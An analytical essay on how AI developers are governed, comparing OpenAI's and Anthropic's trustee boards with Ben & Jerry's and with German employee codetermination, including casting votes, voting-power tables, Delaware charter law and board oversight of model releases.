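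Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the brand's integrity and social mission. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because its independent directors objected to sales in the West Bank. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, and the manufacturer sued. Unilever settled in 2022 by giving the manufacturer the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025.

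Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk, but Altman stayed, most directors left, and safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, later left to start competitors. They argue that Anthropic carries less of this risk because a supermajority of its investors can reportedly end the trust.

The paper acknowledges that two failures do not prove guardians will always fail, and it leaves open whether OpenAI's arrangement is bad for society. It predicts that the current directors will avoid a repeat of 2023 in the short run. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

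### Did the guardians cause the damage?

The clearest harm to OpenAI's investors was the risk of losing everything in November 2023. The company recovered, and by September 2026 the foundation's stake alone was worth nearly $200 billion, more than twice the value of the whole company in the share sale that the dismissal interrupted.

Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value shortly after the Ben & Jerry's announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results around that time, so the dispute can't account for all of the fall. Unilever's chief executive later left, after both the dispute and a failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

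Whether OpenAI's directors damaged their own mission depends on what they were trying to do. If they dismissed Altman to make OpenAI safer, they probably failed. If they dismissed him because they could not trust what he told them, they also failed, but the later departures of safety researchers measure that failure less directly. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI years before anyone tried to dismiss Altman.

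Fried and Reiter also select their cases narrowly. They exclude Bosch because it lacks outside investors of the relevant kind, and the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because their controlling trust and foundation benefit from profits. These exclusions are reasonable, since none of the three has a mission so directly opposed to making money. But they leave only OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's as companies whose investors could not remove the guardians, and such cases attract attention when they end in a public fight.

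Quieter uses of the same power are counterevidence, and a study of only dismissals and boycotts would miss them. Ben & Jerry's directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. Ben & Jerry's then went another 13 years without an open conflict. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models without a staff revolt.

A deeper problem with the lesson about weaker guardians is that in both failures, the directors could start a fight but not win it. Unilever could sell the Israeli rights to Ben & Jerry's over its board's objections, and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. The missions suffered because Unilever and the staff overruled the directors.

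If OpenAI's investors had been able to remove the board in 2023, they would probably have done so the weekend after Altman's dismissal, and he would have returned sooner. This would have spared investors several days of danger, but the directors who distrusted him would still have lost their seats. Or the directors might have foreseen that outcome and never tried to dismiss him, which would have avoided the crisis whether or not their concerns were justified.

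Fried and Reiter accept that an investor override makes guardians less able to protect the mission. Their argument is therefore more useful for deciding whether to buy shares than for designing a board that can stop a dangerous product, because an override deters sound interventions as well as reckless ones. OpenAI's directors might have done better in 2023 with a prepared successor, evidence they could share and support among senior staff, none of which would have required giving investors more power.

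## The German rule applied to AI company boards

The German Act of 1976 gives employees board seats in companies whose shareholders would otherwise fill the whole board. Shareholders fill every board seat at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which all develop advanced AI models, and one or two people control the shareholder vote at each company. Shareholders do not fill the whole board at Anthropic or OpenAI.

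### AI companies with a controlling owner

| Company | Controlling owner | Share of votes in 2026 | Chair of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61 percent | Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | 52.7 percent | John Hennessy, an independent director |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82 percent | Musk, who is also chief executive |

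Zuckerberg holds 61 percent of Meta's votes with only 14 percent of the economic interest, according to NorthStar Asset Management (2026), which asked shareholders to give every share one vote. Meta's directors opposed the change, arguing in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the present structure lets them focus on the long term. Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal with his own votes.

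Control is less secure at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Page's share of the votes at 27.4 percent and Brin's at 25.3 percent. Neither has a majority alone, so if they fell out, as the owners of Volkswagen once did, the other shareholders would decide the vote.

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired Musk's company xAI, and it listed its shares in June. Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders vote as a separate class to elect a majority of the directors, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). CII (2026), a group of institutional investors, complained that Class B holders would keep the right to elect 51 percent of the directors as long as a single Class B share existed.

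Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders with using such power to make decade-long bets that paid off, but finds many other cases in which extra votes entrenched failure.

If Meta kept its 12 seats and followed the German rule, Zuckerberg would choose six directors, employees would elect six, and one of his six would chair the board and break ties. He would win any dispute with the employee directors as long as his own six voted together. Going by the German studies, employee seats might protect some staff from layoffs in a downturn but would probably have little effect on pay or profits.

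The ban on executives joining the supervisory board would change more. Zuckerberg and Musk would each have to choose between running his company and sitting on the board that oversees its managers. Either could still pick half the board and, through those members, the chair, but the chair would be someone else, with a duty to supervise the chief executive. A company could adopt this ban without giving employees any board seats.

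### Proposals for employee directors

The best-known American proposal for codetermination is the Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018 and Congress did not pass. It would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect at least 40 percent of their directors.

The American bill would give employees four of the ten seats on Alphabet's board and shareholders six, so the shareholder side would have a majority without a casting vote. If one of its directors defected, the board would split five to five and the motion would fail. The employee side would need two defectors to pass its own motions, whereas under the German rule it would need only one.

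The bill would cause more trouble at Anthropic. Forty percent of seven seats rounds up to three, and the trust already elects four directors, so no seats would be left for the founders. Anthropic would have to enlarge its board or take seats from the trust.

Shareholders have rejected much smaller steps. One proposal at Alphabet asked the board to include ordinary employees on the initial list from which it chooses new director candidates, without reserving a seat for them. It received 2.55 percent of the votes, according to PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database. If the founders had their present share of the votes and opposed the proposal, only about 5 or 6 percent of the other votes supported it. It would therefore probably have failed even if every share had carried one vote and the founders had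 no extra votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that wants the public to have more say over technology, addresses its advice to the companies themselves. Its *Shared Code* recommends giving staff, from elite engineers to support workers, a formal voice, and cites German codetermination as a model. It also suggests a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold its own board seat. One precedent the paper cites is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten times the normal votes when it went public in 2021.

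The Ginkgo model gives employee shareholders extra votes, so an engineer with a large stake gets more votes than a cleaner with none. Under German codetermination, each employee's vote counts equally in board elections. The Ginkgo model therefore gives the most influence to the employees who would gain most from a higher share price. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that staff may not act in the public interest when a small elite stands to make a great deal of money.

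### Giving a Delaware chair a second vote

A Delaware company can copy the German casting vote under existing law. Section 141(d) of the state's corporation law lets a charter give one or more directors more or less voting power than the others, as the law firm Mintz explains. Meta and Alphabet are Delaware companies and could use this provision. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Texas law would apply.

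Under Delaware law, a chair's casting vote has to be in the company's charter. A joint venture put one in its bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the charter, and Delaware's Court of Chancery held the provision invalid. An agreement between the owners does not make it valid, according to LexPlug's summary of the case, *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*. This makes a casting vote harder to introduce quietly, because shareholders normally have to approve charter changes, while directors can often change the bylaws alone.

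Unlike the German Act, the opening paragraph of Delaware Code's *Board of directors* also lets a charter transfer some of the board's powers to other people. A company that wanted trustees to control the release of dangerous models could try to give them that decision directly, instead of giving them board seats and relying on their directors to win the vote.

### A board of owners, employees and trustees

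Suppose Marlow Instruments is now a Delaware company that develops AI models. It has 12 directors. Ines, who holds 60 percent of the general votes, chooses six, employees elect three, and a trust elects three. Marlow's charter requires the board to approve each new model, and it gives the chair, one of Ines's directors, a second vote when the board is tied.

The executives want to release a model that the employee and trustee directors consider unsafe.

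| Vote on releasing the model | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner directors united, all others opposed | 6 | 6 | Chair releases it |
| One owner director defects | 5 | 7 | No release |
| One owner director other than the chair defects, and one trustee director crosses over | 6 | 6 | Chair releases it |
| Owner directors united, one employee director agrees with them | 7 | 5 | Released without the second vote |

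The non-owners have half the seats but cannot stop Ines unless one of her own directors joins them. Splitting their half between employees and trustees strengthens her position further, because she needs only one director from either group to win outright.

By the Shapley-Shubik index, who holds the second vote matters more than how the non-owners divide their seats. The index measures how often each of the three groups supplies the votes that turn a losing coalition into a winning one, across every order in which the groups could join.

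| Who has the second vote | Owners' power | Employees' power | Trustees' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner director | All | None | None |
| Nobody | Two thirds | One sixth | One sixth |
| A trustee director | One third | One third | One third |

If nobody has a second vote, Ines needs one of the other groups to pass a motion, but they cannot pass one without her. If a trustee director has the second vote, any two groups can defeat the third. Power is divided the same way among the three groups at Volkswagen, but Marlow could create this balance without reallocating any board seats.

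The index assumes that each group votes together. A chief executive who joins the board can make that assumption false, because his interests may differ from those of the owner who put him there.

Suppose the chief executive takes one of Ines's six seats and also chairs the board. To win an ordinary vote, he needs the support of only five of the other 11 directors, while any other director needs six. If he disagrees with Ines about releasing a model and wins over the employees and trustees, he outvotes her five remaining directors seven to five. She can replace him as a director at the next election, or sooner if the charter allows it, but the model may be public by then.

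Suppose the employee and trustee directors want to dismiss him, while Ines wants him to stay. The vote is six to six, and he could use his second vote to keep his own job. Marlow might write a conflict-of-interest rule to prevent this, but the result would depend on its wording. If the rule takes away only his second vote, the motion is tied and fails. If it bars him from voting at all, he loses his job by six votes to five, even though the shareholder side is united in opposing his dismissal.

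Making another of Ines's directors the chair would not help, because the vote would still be six to five. She would be safer if the chief executive had no seat on the board. All six of her directors could then vote, and an independent chair could break the tie in her favour. The German ban on executives joining the supervisory board therefore protects the owner's control as well as the board's independence.

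### When non-owners hold the majority

Non-owners hold half the seats on Marlow's board, but most or all of the seats at Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors in those two companies have too few directors to force a tie, so the German rule's prediction that a united shareholder side will win does not hold at either.

In 2026, after losing the board vote, Volkswagen's management threatened to go to the shareholders' meeting and later got the board to limit which decisions need board consent. An AI company's executives or investors might respond to a lost vote in similar ways, by treating a risky deployment as ordinary business or by making new funding conditional on weaker oversight.

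The trust's majority of seats probably overstates its power over ordinary business, because its directors include current and former business leaders who may see most things as the founders do. But even sympathetic directors have to be persuaded, and an executive who needs at least one of their votes has a reason to answer their questions. A German chair with a second vote and a united shareholder side can win without persuading any employee representative.

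### Staff who own shares and can leave

German employee representatives mostly defend jobs. Many employees at AI companies have less reason to fear unemployment and more reason to care about the share price.

Suppose an engineer at Marlow owns $3 million of its shares, and delaying a model for six months would lower their value by 2 percent. The delay would cost her $60,000, while her job is safe either way. By contrast, a machinist whose factory is about to close may lose his wages, and he probably owns few shares or none. An employee director who voted with her constituents would therefore probably resist the closure but might well approve the model's release.

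Employee stock ownership does not have to come with votes. In 2026, Alphabet asked its shareholders to approve another 200 million Class C shares, which carry no votes, for its staff stock plan. Its employees can therefore profit from a product without having any say over it.

Staff who can easily find another job have more power outside the boardroom. Nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where most of these companies are based. At OpenAI in 2023, employees without board seats reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Seats may therefore add less at an AI company than the German evidence suggests, because the staff may already have more influence.

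Employees sometimes oppose work that would make their company money. Thousands of Alphabet employees signed petitions in 2018 against a military AI contract called Project Maven and a censored search service, according to the shareholder proposal that PRI reproduces. These people were well paid, and many presumably owned shares. Their protests are good evidence that staff care about more than money, but weaker evidence of how they would vote on a flagship model, because neither project was essential to Alphabet's profits and employees would lose much more from a long delay than from signing a petition.

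### Trustees without voters

In the German study of layoffs, employee seats protected only the groups that had colleagues on the board. This gives fairly good reason to expect elected representatives to protect the groups they come from, but little basis for predicting how trustees will act, since nobody outside the trust can vote them out.

A trustee who neglects the mission may lose some reputation, but no constituency will quickly notice and replace them. Trustees could become passive, rely too much on executives, or follow their own enthusiasms. The German record doesn't provide a good measure of how likely these failures are. Bosch's voting trust shows that people without a financial stake can control a large company for decades, but its partners have been preserving a car-parts business and haven't had to hold back a dangerous technology.

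Answering to an electorate can also lead board members to neglect people outside the company, as the diesel fraud at Volkswagen suggests. A trustee is free to consider those people. The neutral member of a German steel company's board has similar freedom, but shareholders' and employees' representatives normally both have to accept that person. Anthropic's trustees choose each other, so they lack even this indirect consent.

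Members of the Collective Intelligence Project's public council would rotate, which would keep them from becoming a permanent elite, and they would not need to sell anything or protect a job. But they would know less than the executives, and one seat on a board of seven or 12 would rarely decide a vote. The council might do more good by publishing its advice than by voting.

### A charter instead of a statute

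German shareholders cannot negotiate employee seats away. This strengthens the employee side even when it loses votes, because it will keep its seats after the next restructuring. The seats at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on charters and agreements. Investors know that trustees could lawfully agree to weaken their own powers in return for urgently needed money.

A well-written charter is nevertheless hard to change. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment and the shareholders to approve it. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class normally gets a separate vote, so a trust that holds all the shares in its class can block the change. Unlike the German employees, however, the trust has no protection against being persuaded to agree.

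Statutes also bind owners less firmly than they appear to. German companies can avoid parity by adopting the European company form, but only while they are still growing. An American company can choose the state where it incorporates, and SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. AI developers are mostly young and growing fast, so a German-style law would have to apply to them early to be much stronger than a charter.

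### Information and the chief executive

An American board may depend on the chief executive it oversees for much of its information. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described this problem at OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI's leadership appointed the internal group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, and the board relied on that group for the information it needed to challenge the leadership. The group's members had no protection against removal.

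Adding seats for outsiders would not fix incomplete reporting to the board. Three employee directors and three trustees who receive the same incomplete report as everyone else will probably reach the same mistaken conclusion. If executives on the board make it harder for directors to get independent advice, non-owner seats may make less difference at an AI company than the division of votes suggests.

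The contrast with Germany is less sharp in practice. Volkswagen and Bosch chose former finance chiefs to chair their supervisory boards, and German board members also depend heavily on what managers tell them. Alphabet, meanwhile, has an independent chair and lets directors hire outside advisers without management's consent. Having one board or two probably matters less than whether directors can get information from people whose careers the chief executive does not control.

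### Fast and technical decisions

A factory closure takes months or years to negotiate, and a board member can understand the main choice without being an engineer. A decision about an AI model, by contrast, may depend on the results of a test that finished the day before. An American board usually meets only several times a year, so staff may already have run a dangerous experiment or deployed an AI system on the company's own computers before the directors meet.

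This weakens any prediction drawn from German votes on plants and executives. Non-owner directors are likely to have less influence over an individual test than over who runs the company, how much it spends on safety and what conditions a model must meet. They could still have a large effect if they set those conditions in advance. OpenAI's safety committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed, so part-time overseers can intervene when a release comes to them for approval.

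Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that company law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would give a few directors time to learn the subject, and a committee required by law would be harder to abandon than a voluntary one. But the directors would still depend on the staff below them. Caputo would go further and protect internal safety teams from dismissal, have the board approve their members, and pay for them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would cause friction and slow some useful work.

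A separate German rule lets employee representatives at steel companies veto the appointment or dismissal of the labour director. An AI company could give trustees or employee directors a similar veto over its head of safety. The head of safety would see a problem long before the next board meeting and could report it without fear that the executive responsible would dismiss them. But the other executives might stop confiding in someone they did not fully choose.

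### Would the German Act exempt an AI developer?

The 1976 *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* does not apply to companies that "directly and essentially" pursue political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims, among others. The German word translated as "essentially", *überwiegend*, means "predominantly". The Act also exempts companies whose predominant aim is to inform or express opinions, where the constitution protects that work as part of the freedom of the press and broadcasting.

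An AI developer incorporated in Germany might claim a scientific aim because it employs researchers, publishes some of their findings and may have a mission to benefit humanity. But using science to make products for sale does not appear to be enough to establish that aim. Bayer employs thousands of scientists and develops medicines that save lives, and employees still hold half the seats on its supervisory board. An AI company that earned most of its revenue from subscriptions and business customers would look much more like Bayer than like a research institute.

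A charitable owner would not exempt an AI company either. Bosch is subject to the Act even though a charitable foundation owns most of it, because the company itself makes car parts and other goods. The word "directly" refers to what a company does, not to where its profits go. On that reading, OpenAI's operating company could not rely on the foundation's charitable work. A public benefit corporation's stated purpose should also make little difference if its main activity is selling access to a model.

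The media exemption gives a developer a better argument, since a newspaper can qualify while making a profit. The law protects a publisher's freedom to set its editorial line without interference from employee representatives. A company that decides how a chatbot should discuss abortion or an election is making something like editorial choices. But people also use the same model to write software, translate contracts and check spreadsheets. A court would have to find that informing the public was the predominant aim, which seems unlikely for a general-purpose product. A small company that made only an AI news service would have a much stronger case.

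Most developers would be exempt from parity anyway, because it applies only above 2,000 employees. When its staff revolted in 2023, OpenAI had about 770 employees, and investors were about to value it at $86 billion. Even if all of those employees had worked in Germany, they would have been entitled to a third of the supervisory board, not half. The German threshold is based on the assumption that a powerful company needs a large workforce, which is less reliable for AI developers. The American bill's threshold of $1 billion in revenue would suit them better.

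### Hansmann's case against mixed boards

The law professor Henry Hansmann explained in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why control of a company usually belongs to a single group, such as investors, farmers in a cooperative or partners in a law firm. Members of one group want roughly the same thing. When people with different interests share control, they spend more time arguing, form alliances and settle on compromises that may suit nobody. Hansmann counts these problems as costs of ownership. A company should share control with another group only if the benefit exceeds these costs.

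Suppose Marlow's board has $100 million to spend and a trustee director holds the second vote, so any two groups can defeat the third.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Dividends | Safety research | Higher pay |
| Employees, who also own shares | Higher pay | Dividends | Safety research |
| Trustees | Safety research | Higher pay | Dividends |

Owners and employees prefer dividends to safety research. Owners and trustees prefer safety research to higher pay. But employees and trustees prefer higher pay to dividends. Whichever option the board chooses, two of the three groups prefer another. The outcome depends on the order of the votes, and whoever sets the agenda can exploit that.

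If one of Ines's directors has the second vote instead, her side wins every vote and Marlow pays the dividend. The German casting vote avoids most of the problem that worried Hansmann by leaving the final decision with one group. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well a board would work if the groups really shared control.

German steel companies are a better test of whether people with opposing interests can run a business together, because neither side has a casting vote. Their boards have functioned since the early 1950s, which suggests that it is possible. However, those boards had only two sides, and a long-established union represented one of them. An AI company with founders, investors, employees and trustees could split in more ways.

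Investors are also less united than the argument requires. Lower Saxony, a Volkswagen shareholder, often sides with the company's employees. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's listing created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. Anthropic's shareholders include founders who plan to give most of their money away and companies that sell it computing power. Taking seats away from the trust would leave many conflicting interests. Giving one person control, as SpaceX does, removes more of them, but then nobody can outvote that person when they make a mistake.

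A more basic reply is that Hansmann's theory counts only the costs to people who do business with a company, such as its investors, workers and customers. A three-month argument over a model hurts all of them. But if the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the delay may greatly benefit people who have never dealt with the company. Mixed boards will probably be slower and quarrel more, as Hansmann's argument implies. That is mostly a loss for a car-parts maker, but an AI developer's trustees may have been appointed partly to cause delay.
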